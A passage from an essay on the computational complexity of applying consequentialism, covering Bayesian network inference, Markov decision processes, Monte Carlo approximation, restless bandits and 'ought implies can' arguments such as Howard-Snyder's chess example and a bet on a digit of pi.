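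In *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and de Campos list the threshold question as PP-complete even when the agent has observed nothing. The difficulty depends much more on the structure of the network than on the evidence. Suppose that 50 yes-or-no facts form a chain, in which each depends only on the one before. The first has a probability of 0.5, and each later fact has a probability of 0.9 if the previous one is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability of the second is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55, and the probability of the third is (0.55 × 0.9) + (0.45 × 0.2) = 0.585. Each calculation needs only the probability of the previous fact. In general, a chain of n variables with v possible values each takes about n × v² steps, which is 200 here, compared with about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ combinations if we listed them all.

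The same method works for networks that are close to being trees. A network's treewidth measures how close it is, and a chain has a treewidth of 1. Kwisthout and de Campos report that exact inference takes polynomial time if the treewidth has a fixed limit. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no facts with a treewidth of 5 takes tens of thousands of steps, which is trivial for a computer. Most experts believe that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. Kwisthout and de Campos also report that, if this is true, inference time has to grow almost exponentially with the treewidth. In that case, a better algorithm would not make densely connected networks easy.

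### Choosing again and again

Most treatments involve a series of decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents such a series with a set of states and a set of actions. Each action brings a reward and leads to the next state with known probabilities. Suppose a doctor sees a patient every week for 20 weeks. Each week the patient is in one of three states, and the doctor chooses one of four treatments. A policy specifies a treatment for every state in every week, so there are 4⁶⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, possible policies.

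The doctor doesn't have to compare them all. She can start with the last week, work out the best treatment for each state, and then use the results to do the same for the week before:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here Vₜ(s) is the highest expected total reward from week t onwards for a patient in state s, R is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. Each week takes 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 multiplications, so all 20 weeks take at most 720. This method, called dynamic programming, works because the reward the doctor can expect from now on depends only on the patient's current state and the weeks left, not on how the patient got there. Stenseke's agent fails because its plans had no structure of this kind.

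Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis compared this problem with two others in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). In one, a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the doctor sees only test results related to the patient's state. In the other, she observes nothing and has to fix all the treatments in advance.

| What the agent observes | Complexity of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| The state itself | P-complete |
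| Something related to the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete |

The POMDP is harder because a policy has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of results. If each week's test has two possible results, a policy for the doctor's 20 decisions has to cover 1,048,575 different sequences. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, even with unlimited preparation, an agent most likely can't carry out the best policy efficiently step by step. If the doctor observes nothing, there are still about 1.1 × 10¹² possible lists of 20 treatments, but she can calculate the expected value of any one list quickly, which is why this version of the problem is in NP.

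So more information can make the computation harder. The agent who sees everything has the easiest problem, but the agent who sees a little has a harder one than the agent who sees nothing. A little information can't make an agent worse off if she is free to ignore it, but finding the policy that uses it best is harder than finding the best policy without it. People usually have partial information, so an evidence-relative consequentialist who plans ahead typically faces the hardest of the three problems.

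Expected value can be hard to compute even for a simple policy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies that can be written down compactly. Finding the best of these is probably easier than finding the best policy of any size, but calculating the expected reward of even one of them in a partially observable process is PP-complete.

Fully observed problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can be very large. A patient described by 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million possible states. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argued in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995) that although MDPs have efficient solutions in theory, large ones still needed practical algorithms. Martin Mundhenk and colleagues showed in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) that for some very compact descriptions,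 no polynomial-time method exists for finding the best policy. Unlike most of the results above, this one doesn't rest on an unproved assumption about NP.

With partial observation and no limit on the number of steps, the problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Omid Madani and colleagues proved this for the question of whether any policy achieves a given target. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* mentions the result and shows that several restricted versions are decidable, though they may take exponential time. A consequentialist who counts an act's effects with no time limit faces the unrestricted version. If the effects end at some known point, an algorithm can in principle find the answer, but it may take far too long.

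### Is consequentialism harder to apply than its rivals?

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined what hedonism, consequentialism and deontology each require of an act, and analysed how long it takes to check. He found that hedonism was the least complex and that the other two were in equivalent complexity classes. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), report that consequentialism and deontology both take exponential time in the worst case.

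Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, reached a different result for whole plans. In their model, variables describe the world, actions change the variables, and some events happen automatically at set times. Each fact and each action has a moral value, and the value of a plan's final state is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it. In their version of the trolley problem, a trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4 if the bystander pulls the lever and 1 − 5 = −4 if the bystander does nothing. They asked how hard it is to check whether a given plan is permissible under each of several principles.

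| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | It contains no intrinsically bad action | Linear in the plan's length |
| Do no harm | Leaving out some of its actions would not have avoided any harm that results | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would have avoided any harm that results | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | No other plan would lead to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

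(The class co-NP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no".) Stenseke and Balkenius report that a longer 2020 article by the same authors confirmed the contrast between deontology and utilitarianism.

The proof for utilitarianism is another reduction. It starts with any planning problem, such as how to get a robot through a factory, and adds two facts worth 1 each. The robot can make the first true immediately, but can make the second true only after reaching its original goal. The plan of making the first fact true and then stopping leads to a state worth 1. Utilitarianism permits this plan if and only if the robot has no way to reach a state worth 2, which means that the original problem has no solution. A quick way to judge plans by the utilitarian principle would therefore give a quick way to find out whether any planning problem of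 this kind has a solution, and that question is PSPACE-complete.

Lindner and colleagues use no probabilities and judge plans by their actual results, so their theorem applies to the actual-consequence view and shows that it has computational problems of its own. In the coin example, finding the actual value of one act in a known state took a single pass, but comparing a plan with every alternative can be intractable even for an agent who knows everything about the world. The actual-consequence view therefore avoids the difficulty of evaluating a single act under uncertainty, but not the difficulty of searching through the alternatives for the best one. A theory that requires people to maximise expected value faces both difficulties.

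The search is hard because utilitarianism requires the best plan. Lindner and colleagues also consider the principle of double effect, which requires, among other things, that a plan's final state have a positive value. A computer can check that requirement in polynomial time because it doesn't have to compare the plan with others. A consequentialist who required only good enough results could check a plan just as easily if its results were certain. If they were uncertain, even checking whether the expected value is high enough could be as hard as counting the cases in the coin example.

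Deontology seems easy in this model partly because each action is already labelled as intrinsically bad or not. The model leaves out the work of deciding, for instance, whether a misleading remark counts as a lie. The do-no-harm principle isn't utilitarian either, yet checking it is intractable because it requires considering what would have happened if the agent had left out various parts of the plan. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) similarly reports that deciding whether an agent's moral values conflict, so that no plan satisfies all of them, is PSPACE-complete. The difficulty therefore seems to come from considering alternative courses of action, which many theories besides consequentialism require.

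The findings of Reynolds and of Lindner and colleagues may be compatible, although Stenseke and Balkenius describe them as conflicting. A complexity result applies only to a precisely defined problem, and "applying deontology" can refer to many different problems.

### What a worst-case result leaves open

None of these theorems shows that a particular decision is hard, and Jill's original choice between three drugs is still easy. An intractability result means that no fast method is likely to work for every problem of a certain kind, but the hard problems may be rare or never arise in practice. A tractability result doesn't guarantee speed either, since a method that takes n¹⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use on a table with a thousand entries.

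An agent that meets the same situations repeatedly can also do the computation once and reuse the result. Stenseke and Balkenius tested three simple algorithms in ten simulated situations, with values for the actions drawn at random from −40 to +40. The agents had to learn these values by trying the actions. One algorithm tried every action and then compared all the recorded values each time the situation came up again. Another repeated any action that had turned out well enough, which was faster but led to worse results. The third found the best action once and stored it as a rule. It achieved the same results as the first with a twentieth of the computation. This is a small-scale version of the old utilitarian defence of moral rules, but the stored rules worked because the situations and values never changed.

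Stenseke concludes from his survey that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion is reasonable if a perfect machine must solve every problem of these kinds exactly and in a practical amount of time. It doesn't rule out a machine that finds the exact expected value of every treatment in one hospital, if the relevant facts form a network of low treewidth. But Stenseke warns that a constrained network may fail to capture the real causes. To keep the treewidth low, the designers might have to leave out a rare interaction between two drugs, and the machine's answers would then be exact only for the simplified model.

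## Does settling for an approximate expected value remove the difficulty?

A doctor choosing between treatments rarely needs their exact expected values. If one treatment has an expected value of about 75 and another about 0, an error of 5 in either won't change her choice. Allowing errors of this size makes the coin example easy to solve. It helps much less when she has detailed evidence about her patient, when there is a tiny chance of disaster, or when she has to plan a long series of treatments.

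### Averaging simulated outcomes

The usual way to approximate an expected value is Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces the complete list of outcomes with a random sample. A computer simulates the act once, using random numbers to settle each uncertain fact according to its probability, and records the value of the result. It repeats this many times and averages the values. Outcomes turn up roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so the average tends towards the expected value.

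In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that shows how many simulations are enough. If the simulations are independent and every value lies between a and b, the probability that the average of n simulations is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²)

For values between −100 and +100, b − a is 200. Keeping the error under 5 with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes 200² × ln(40) / (2 × 5²) simulations, or about 2,950.

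| Largest acceptable error | Confidence | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | About 740 |
| 5 | 95% | About 2,950 |
| 5 | 99.9% | About 6,080 |
| 1 | 95% | About 73,800 |

Halving the error takes four times as many simulations, while increasing the confidence takes relatively few more. The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in the formula. In the example with 100 coins and 300 conditions, the treatment is worth either 0 or 100, so about 740 simulations are enough for an error under 5. That takes at most 222,000 checks, whereas the exact method had to go through about 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases.

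Monte Carlo estimation removes much of the work that Feldman described, because Jill no longer has to list every way the world might turn out. But she still needs a simulator with the right probabilities and values, and no such simulator exists for the bednet donor's choice.

### Choosing needs only a ranking

Jill can choose well with rough estimates. If three drugs have expected values of 75, 0 and 0, she will rank the best one first as long as every estimate is within 37.5 of the true value. With about 70 simulations of each drug, the chance that all three estimates are that close is at least 95 per cent.

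Treatments that are nearly equal take more simulations to rank, but a mistake about them also matters less. If every estimate is off by less than 5, the treatment with the highest estimate has an expected value less than 10 below that of the best one. Comparing two treatments seemed as hard as calculating an exact expected value only because the comparison had to be right even when the two were almost equal. Someone who makes expected value the criterion of rightness must still say that a doctor who misses the best treatment by 0.001 acts wrongly, even though most patients wouldn't care about so small a loss.

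Testing the options against the same simulated events also helps. The leader of the avalanche rescue could simulate the rescue with and without snowmobiles, keeping the climbers in the same cave and the team's search order the same. The snowmobiles would save ten lives in every pair of simulations, so she would hardly need more than one pair.

Approximation is still difficult when there are many alternatives. To be 95 per cent confident that its estimates of the expected values of Feldman's 24,000 drugs are all within 5 of the correct figures, a computer would need about 11,000 simulations of each drug, or 264 million in total. That is feasible if each simulation is quick. For the 2.3 trillion combinations of three drugs, it would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ simulations.

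### Conditioning on the evidence

On the evidence-relative view, a doctor needs the probabilities given everything she has observed about her patient. The simplest way to get them is to simulate patients in general, discard those who don't match her observations, and average the results for the rest. Suppose her patient has 20 findings, such as symptoms and test results, and each one eliminates half of the simulated patients who matched the earlier ones. About one simulated patient in a million will match all 20. To get 2,950 matches, she would have to simulate about 3.1 billion patients, or about 3.2 trillion with ten more such findings. The findings don't have to be unusual, because almost any detailed description of a real person fits very few people.

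A better method might waste fewer simulations, but probably no method is fast in every case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard (Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). This is true whether the estimate has to be within a fixed amount or a fixed factor of the true probability. Using random numbers doesn't avoid the problem unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions, which complexity theorists doubt.

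A variation on the coin example shows why rough answers can be hard to get. Suppose that each condition now mentions three facts, and that the doctor has observed that all the conditions hold but still can't see the coins. One drug helps if x₁ is true, and another helps if it is false. Suppose she also has a fast method for choosing between them. Using it, she may get the odds badly wrong, but she never chooses a drug that is certain to fail.

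If the method recommends the first drug, at least one arrangement of the coins makes x₁ true and meets all the conditions. She can add "x₁ is true" to her evidence, ask the same question about x₂, and continue until she has settled all 100 coins and has an arrangement that meets every condition. She could do this with any list of conditions, and if no arrangement met them all, she would find out by quickly checking her answer. Finding such an arrangement is NP-hard, so the fast method probably doesn't exist. This argument only requires the method to rank the drugs, so the problem is no easier when she doesn't need a number.

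### When the evidence is manageable

Simulations waste less computation if they start from the findings. In likelihood weighting, the computer sets each finding to what the doctor observed, then weights each simulated patient by the probability that such a patient would have those findings.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test is positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 1 per cent of people who don't. A doctor whose patient has tested positive simulates 1,000 patients and weights each by the probability that such a patient would test positive. Typically, one simulated patient has the disease, with a weight of 0.9, and 999 don't, with a total weight of 9.99. The estimated probability of disease is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99), or about 8 per cent, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on luck. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the simulated patients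 has the disease, which gives an estimate of 0, and if two of them have it, the estimate is about 15 per cent.

In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) developed a variant of this method and proved that it is fast for networks without extreme conditional probabilities. They also turned it into an algorithm that uses no random numbers and whose worst-case running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

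Huggins explains that the condition limits the factor by which the probability of any particular fact can vary with the facts it directly depends on. If 60 per cent of patients with an allergy have a rash, and 2 per cent of other patients do, the probability of the rash varies by a factor of 30, which is acceptable. A rash that never occurs without the allergy violates the condition. An event can be very rare as long as it is about equally rare in every situation. Huggins concludes that the trouble comes from nearly deterministic facts. The coin example fits this conclusion, since the coins completely determine whether each condition holds.

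Medical models are likely to contain some deterministic facts, such as that a patient without an appendix can't have appendicitis. Many findings together can also cause trouble for likelihood weighting, even if none is extreme, because their weights multiply. If twenty findings are each twice as likely with a disease as without it, the weights of simulated patients with and without the disease differ by a factor of about a million. A few simulated patients can then determine nearly the whole estimate.

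### Rare disasters

Suppose a new drug would be worth +75 to Jill's patient but has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. On Feldman's scale, where one death is worth −100, the epidemic is worth −100 million. The risk lowers the drug's expected value by 100, from 75 to about −25, so Jill should prefer any safe drug that does the patient some good.

A run of 2,950 simulations has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the epidemic. The other 99.7 per cent of the time, the estimate is 75, which is 100 too high, and the new drug looks as good as drug B. If a single epidemic turns up, the estimate falls to about −33,800, which is tens of thousands too low.

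This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's bound, because the values no longer lie between −100 and +100. With the epidemic included, the bound gives about 740 trillion simulations for an error under 5. If we also account for how rare the epidemic is, about 1.5 billion are enough. That may be feasible for a simple model, but not for one that takes a minute per simulation.

If Jill knows about the risk, she can multiply the disaster's probability by its value and add the result to an estimate for everything else. When the probability or size of the loss is hard to work out, a computer can simulate the disaster more often than it would really happen and reduce its weight to compensate. If one simulation in ten includes an epidemic, each epidemic counts for one hundred-thousandth of its value, or −1,000, and the average contribution is still −100. About 91,000 simulations are then enough for an error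 under 5.

Both remedies require somebody to know roughly what could cause the disaster. Dagum and Chavez (1993) show in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that the number of simulations needed to estimate a probability to within a given factor grows as the probability gets smaller, and that no finite number is enough if the probability is zero. It is NP-hard to determine whether the number is finite. A doctor who has run a billion simulations without an epidemic may therefore have no practical way to tell whether an epidemic is impossible or just very rare.

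Averaging fails completely if there is no limit to how good or bad the outcomes could be. Wilkinson's Aquila game, for example, has no expected value, and enormous totals are so common in it that running ten times as many simulations typically moves the average about ten times further from zero.

### Looking several choices ahead

A doctor who plans a series of treatments has to estimate the value of later choices as well. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe her patient, there are too many states for ordinary dynamic programming, even if she can observe all of them. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that she could plan with a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a reward and a random next state. Their method works out what to do in the current state only:

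1. From the current state, simulate each action C times.
2. From each resulting state, simulate each action C times again, and continue until the simulations reach H steps ahead.
3. Starting with the last step, estimate each action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the C states it led to.
4. Give each state the value of its best action, and work back to the present.

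With k actions, the running time grows as (kC)ᴴ and doesn't depend on the number of states, which can even be infinite. Planning requires only the average value of what could happen next, and a small sample estimates that fairly well even though it gives a poor picture of all the possibilities.

The running time grows exponentially with the horizon, H. With four treatments and ten simulations of each, looking three weeks ahead takes about 66,000 simulations, and looking 20 weeks ahead takes about 1.1 × 10³². Guaranteeing a near-optimal policy takes even more simulations. Suppose there are two actions, rewards are discounted by 10 per cent per step, and the policy may fall short of the optimum by up to a tenth of the largest possible total reward. The formula then gives a horizon of 79 steps and a running time of roughly 10⁸⁷² computational steps.

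Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the work, such as taking fewer samples at steps further in the future, merging branches that reach the same state, or ending the simulations early and using a learned estimate of value. But they prove that a planner with only a simulator can't avoid exponential growth in general. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, and only one sequence of choices leads to a reward. For 20 choices there are about a million sequences, and the agent learns nothing along the way that helps it find the right one.

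Discounting shortens the horizon. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a week, everything after the first 22 weeks accounts for less than a tenth of the largest possible total. At 1 per cent a week, it takes 230 weeks to reach that point. A consequentialist who thinks that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs has no moral reason to discount it, so she can't shorten the horizon this way. She could use the method for a fixed number of steps, but then she would ignore later effects that she considers just as important.

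### Dividing attention

Approximation is harder still in some problems where several things change at once. Suppose a nurse can visit one patient an hour. If each patient's condition changed only when she visited, she would face a multi-armed bandit problem. She could solve it by calculating the Gittins index for each patient separately and visiting the patient with the highest.

Real patients get better or worse while they wait, which makes this a restless bandit problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *The Complexity of Optimal Queueing Network Control*, proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard even if the nurse knows exactly how each patient will change with and without a visit.

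Settling for an approximately optimal policy doesn't always remove the difficulty. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) considers cases in which the probability that an option has changed moves in only one direction as the option goes unattended for longer. Without that restriction, no efficient method can get within a fixed factor of the best result, unless P = NP. *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a stronger result about reaching a target reward at the lowest cost. Finding a solution within a fixed factor of that cost is PSPACE-hard, however large the factor, even if every cost is 0 or 1.

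Some special cases are much easier. A review, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026), describes an efficient algorithm for one class of problems that guarantees nearly half the best possible average reward. That class includes choosing which radio channels to use when the user can't observe them all. The review also mentions guarantees for related problems with features such as interference between channels. Having many options can also help. *LP-based policies for restless bandits* (2021) studies decision makers who can attend to a fixed share of many independent options, and gives conditions under which a policy gets close to the best one very quickly as the number of options grows. A hospital might be able to use such a policy for routine visits if its patients' conditions don't affect one another, but not during an outbreak in which patients infect each other.

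### A warning from cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about the mind. Many explain perception and reasoning as probability calculations, and they often answer the objection that these are intractable by saying that the mind only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability". Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations, which is NP-hard. Finding an explanation almost as probable is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is above a fixed threshold, however low.

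Approximate methods often run quickly and give good answers, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on a restricted set of problems, for which the calculation is tractable. Kwisthout and colleagues recommend identifying what makes those problems easy, such as low treewidth in the network, and claiming tractability only where that condition holds.

Consequentialists who say that people can approximate expected value should also specify which choices they mean. The claim is true of Jill's choice between three drugs, and of many choices with a few clear options and moderate stakes. It needs a separate argument when a choice depends on dozens of observations or on a one-in-a-million catastrophe, because people's success with easier choices doesn't show that they can approximate expected value in these harder ones.

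Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) recommend that psychologists revise a theory that attributes an intractable calculation to the mind, instead of adding that the mind uses shortcuts. Moral theories don't have to describe how people actually think, so this advice doesn't count against expected value as a criterion of rightness, but it does apply to expected value as a decision procedure. If doctors should in fact compare a few treatments using only the most important findings, a consequentialist can recommend that procedure directly and defend it by its results.

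Simpler procedures may only move the difficulty elsewhere. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine three theories on which the mind avoids intractable calculations by giving up on finding the best answer, on solving every kind of problem, or on both. One of them holds that people rely on an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules. On all three theories, part of the work shifts from the thinker to the process that gave the mind its methods, such as evolution. Similarly, if a hospital gives its doctors simple rules, somebody has to find out which rules lead to good results, and that can be as hard as the calculations the rules replace.

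## Can an act be a duty for an agent unable to work out which act it is?

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people are obliged to do something only if they are able to do it. John Gardner calls the usual attribution of this principle to Kant "correct but misleading", because Kant argued from what people ought to do to what they must be able to do. Critics of the actual-consequence view argue in the other direction, saying that people can't do what the view requires, so they have no obligation to do it.

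### A novice against Karpov

The best-known version of this argument comes from Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*. She says that she can't beat Anatoly Karpov, a former world chess champion, even though she is able to play every move in some winning sequence. She thinks that producing the best consequences is beyond people in the same way:

1. On the actual-consequence view, people ought to produce the best consequences available to them.
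2. People ought to do something only if they can do it.
3. People usually can't produce the best consequences, because they don't know how.
4. So the actual-consequence view is false.

The argument depends on what "can" means in the third step. On Howard-Snyder's account, people can do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that they will. The tennis player Pete Sampras can ace most opponents, even if he sometimes misses. A novice cannot beat Karpov at chess, because a novice who chose to do so would almost certainly lose.

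The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt thereby shows that he can. If so, a novice who beats Karpov by a fluke was able to beat him. Howard-Snyder doesn't think this would rescue objective consequentialism. She says people are so unlikely to guess which acts are best that she would accept that the theory has about a one in a billion chance of being true. This concession is odd, because the truth of a moral theory presumably doesn't depend on whether anyone guesses well.

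### Carlson's safe

Erik Carlson raised two objections in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999). He compared producing the best consequences with opening a safe when you don't know its ten-digit combination. His first objection is that there is a good sense in which you can open the safe, because you can dial any ten digits, including the ones that would open it.

Andrić (2016) thinks this makes it too easy to count as able to do something. He borrows an example from Eric Wiland, who says most people can't write an article explaining how to cure AIDS. They could type each letter, but nobody thinks they fail in a duty by not typing the letters in the right order.

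Carlson's second objection is that the actual-consequence view requires a particular act, such as dialling 448-961-5237, which has the property of producing the best consequences. There is a sense in which people can't produce the best consequences, but the view doesn't require them to do so in that sense. Howard-Snyder replies that the theory then becomes a huge list of unrelated duties. One person has to play certain chess moves, another to check her email, and a third to take two steps to the left.

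Andrić defends a version of Carlson's second objection. The statement that an act is obligatory if and only if it has the best consequences explains what the duties on the list have in common, but it isn't itself a duty. The novice is obliged to play the winning moves, which she can do, but she has no further duty to beat Karpov, which she can't do.

Someone might object that people ought to do what they ought to do, and that the novice can't. Andrić answers that the claim is trivially true only if it means that someone who ought to play certain moves ought to play those moves. It doesn't follow that she must play them *as* the moves she ought to play. He adds that theories of rights need the same distinction. If opening a door will injure someone behind it, such a theory can imply that you ought not to open it, even if you have no way of knowing that anyone is there.

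This seems to be a good answer to Howard-Snyder. The novice can still complain that she doesn't know which moves to play, but as Andrić recognises, that complaint is about guidance, not ability.

In *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, Hicks connects the two by defining ability more strictly. She holds that people ought to do something only if they can do it in response to the reasons for it, in a way that fits how they are already disposed to respond to reasons. In her version of the drug case, the risky drug would cure the patient. But a careful doctor could prescribe it only by suddenly coming to believe, for no reason, that it was the cure, or ceasing to care about risk or evidence. Hicks doesn't count a choice that depends on such a change as a full exercise of the doctor's agency, so on her view the doctor has no duty to make it. A less careful doctor might have different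 duties, because abilities in this sense depend on a person's psychology.

### When agents don't know what they are unable to do

Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, examine the argument that people's duties must depend on their own perspective because "ought" is supposed to guide them. Guidance can conflict with ability when people don't know that they are unable to intend what looks like the best option. Vollmer (2025), in *Inability, perspective, and the deliberative ought*, defends the idea of guidance against such cases.

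Suppose a lifeguard sees a child in trouble and thinks she should dive in. She could throw a rope instead. She doesn't know that she has a phobia that will stop her from even forming the intention to dive. If "ought" implies "can", it isn't true that she ought to dive. But her own view of the situation can't guide her to throw the rope, because diving looks better to her.

Vollmer replies that the question people ask when they deliberate has presuppositions. He argues that these are false in such cases, so there is no particular option that the person ought to choose. Howard-Snyder thinks that people are rarely completely unable to find out what they ought to do, and that when they are, there may be nothing they ought to do.

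### A bet on a digit of pi

Judging acts by the evidence doesn't solve the novice's problem, because she mainly lacks the ability to calculate how the game will go. Suppose she reaches a position in which she can force checkmate in twelve moves, whatever Karpov does. She knows the position and the rules, which together determine the best move. With about 30 legal moves available at each turn, there are roughly 10³⁴ sequences to consider. Her evidence implies that one particular move wins, but she can't work out which.

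This lets us build a Jackson case with no missing evidence. Mira manages a charity's money. She can bet on whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is odd or even, or decline and receive a guaranteed 75 for the charity.

| Option | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Expected value at a probability of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on odd | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Bet on even | −100 | +100 | 0 |
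| Decline | +75 | +75 | +75 |

The numbers are the same as in the drug case, and Mira should obviously decline. But she knows the definition of pi, which determines the digit, even though a computer producing 10¹⁸ digits a second would need about 32,000 years to reach it. If the digit is odd, the probability that it is odd, given what she knows, is 1, and betting on odd has an expected value of 100. If it is even, the same is true of betting on even. Either way, declining doesn't maximise expected value on her evidence, and she knows this.

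The probabilities have these values because the standard theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent is certain of every logical and mathematical truth and of everything that follows from what she is certain of. Real people never meet this condition, but assuming it causes no problem in the drug case, because Jill could not work out which drug is the cure just by thinking.

If Jackson's case shows that actual value is the wrong standard, Mira's case seems to show that ideal expected value is wrong too. A defender of expected value could say that declining is wrong but blameless, but defenders of actual value say the same about Jill's safe drug, and anyone who rejects their answer needs a reason to accept it here. Vollmer's reply doesn't help either, because Mira isn't mistaken about her abilities. She knows that she can place either bet and that she can't work out which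 one would win.

The obvious alternative is to let Mira use a probability of 1/2. Mason's standard allows this, since a reasonable person in Mira's position would not know the digit. But such probabilities break the usual rules, so it is hard to say what they are.

### Which conclusions should count?

Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, discusses a similar bet. He quotes the statistician L. J. Savage, who noticed that his own theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone may know one fact, and know that it implies another, without having put the two together. On this view, Mira can reasonably give each result a probability of 1/2 until she does the calculation. Afterwards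 she should change each probability to 0 or 1, although she has learned nothing new about the world.

This gives the right answer for Mira, but it may excuse too much. Suppose a nurse knows that her patient is allergic to penicillin and that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. She doesn't put the two facts together and gives him amoxicillin. If only the conclusions she has drawn count, giving him the drug may have the highest expected value. Most people would say she ought to have worked out that it was dangerous. A plausible standard has to count this easy inference but not the calculation of the digit of pi.

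### How long should Mira think?

The difference seems to be that one inference takes a moment and the other takes longer than anyone will live. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished type 1 rationality, which means maximising expected utility, from type 2 rationality, which means maximising it after allowing for the time and effort of thinking.

Suppose Mira's bet is about an earlier digit, and each minute of delay costs the charity 1. Computing the digit will take either 10 or 40 minutes, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

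| Plan | Result if it takes 10 minutes | Result if it takes 40 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline at once | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Compute until finished | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Compute for 10 minutes, then decline if unfinished | 90 | 65 | 77.5 |
| Spend a minute finding out how long it will take, then choose | 89 | 74 | 81.5 |

The last plan is the best of the four, but Mira has to draw up the table to see this, which also takes time. If it takes her ten minutes, she loses more than the 6.5 she stands to gain over declining at once. She could first consider whether the table is worth drawing up, but that would take time too. Railton noticed this regress, and Good's definition includes no rule for where it should stop.

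The computer scientist Stuart Russell avoided the regress by evaluating an agent's program instead of its separate decisions. An agent is boundedly optimal if no other program its hardware could run would do better on average in the situations it will face. The program may include some thinking about how long to think, but only as much as improves the agent's average performance. An agent can meet this standard even if neither it nor anyone else has proved that its program is the best.

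But a designer still has to find the program. Although she could type out any program of a given length, including the best one, she may have no way to tell which one is best. She is then in the same position as the chess novice. If bounded optimality is a criterion of rightness, it can require something that nobody knows how to identify, just as the actual-consequence view does.

### Tractability as a limit on duty

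Stenseke's "Moral Tractability Thesis" generalizes the idea that morality can't demand impossible calculations. He suggests that if tractability limits human moral thinking, it also limits which problems we can reasonably expect a follower of a moral theory to solve. In his introductory example, a customer at a salad bar with 30 ingredients can't find the best combination because there are more than a billion to compare.

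It is reasonable not to expect the customer to solve this problem. It doesn't follow that we can't expect him to make the best salad, since he can pick up every ingredient in it. To conclude that he has no duty to make it because he can't work out which one it is, we need something like Howard-Snyder's argument, and Andrić's answer to that argument applies here too.

Complexity theory also can't show that a single act is out of reach, because its results are about whole families of problems. One very short program prints "odd" and another prints "even". One of them gives Mira the right answer at once, and her difficulty is not knowing which.

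Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, give a formal account of how agents with limited resources could approximate a moral ideal. An agent has to choose how many people, groups and relationships to distinguish, which they call breadth, b, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which they call depth, H. In their simplest model, the cost must stay within a budget B:

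αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. If all three equal 1 and the budget is 1,000, an agent that distinguishes 10 items can look 99 steps ahead, but one that distinguishes 100 can look only 9 steps ahead.

Their example concerns a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly. The table gives the total value of each choice, and numbers closer to zero are better.

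| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Also sanction the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

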